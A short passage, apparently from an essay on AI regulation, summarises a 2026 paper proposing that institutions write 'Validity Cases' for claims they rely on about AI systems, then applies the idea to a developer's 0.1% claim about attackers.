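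*Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee, 2026) proposes responses short of a halt, though it deals with AI systems that make judgements about people, such as job applicants. It builds on the EU's AI Act, which already addresses assumptions about what data measure in high-risk systems. An institution would write a "Validity Case" for each claim it relies on, setting out the evidence, the assumptions and the uses they permit. If the justification failed, the institution would have to narrow the permitted use, find more evidence, withdraw the claim or reconsider the decisions the claim affected. Similarly, if the intrusion developer cannot defend the assumption that attackers lack a better method than its own, it could withdraw the 0.1% claim for the general public and offer the model only to vetted users whose methods it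 has tested.
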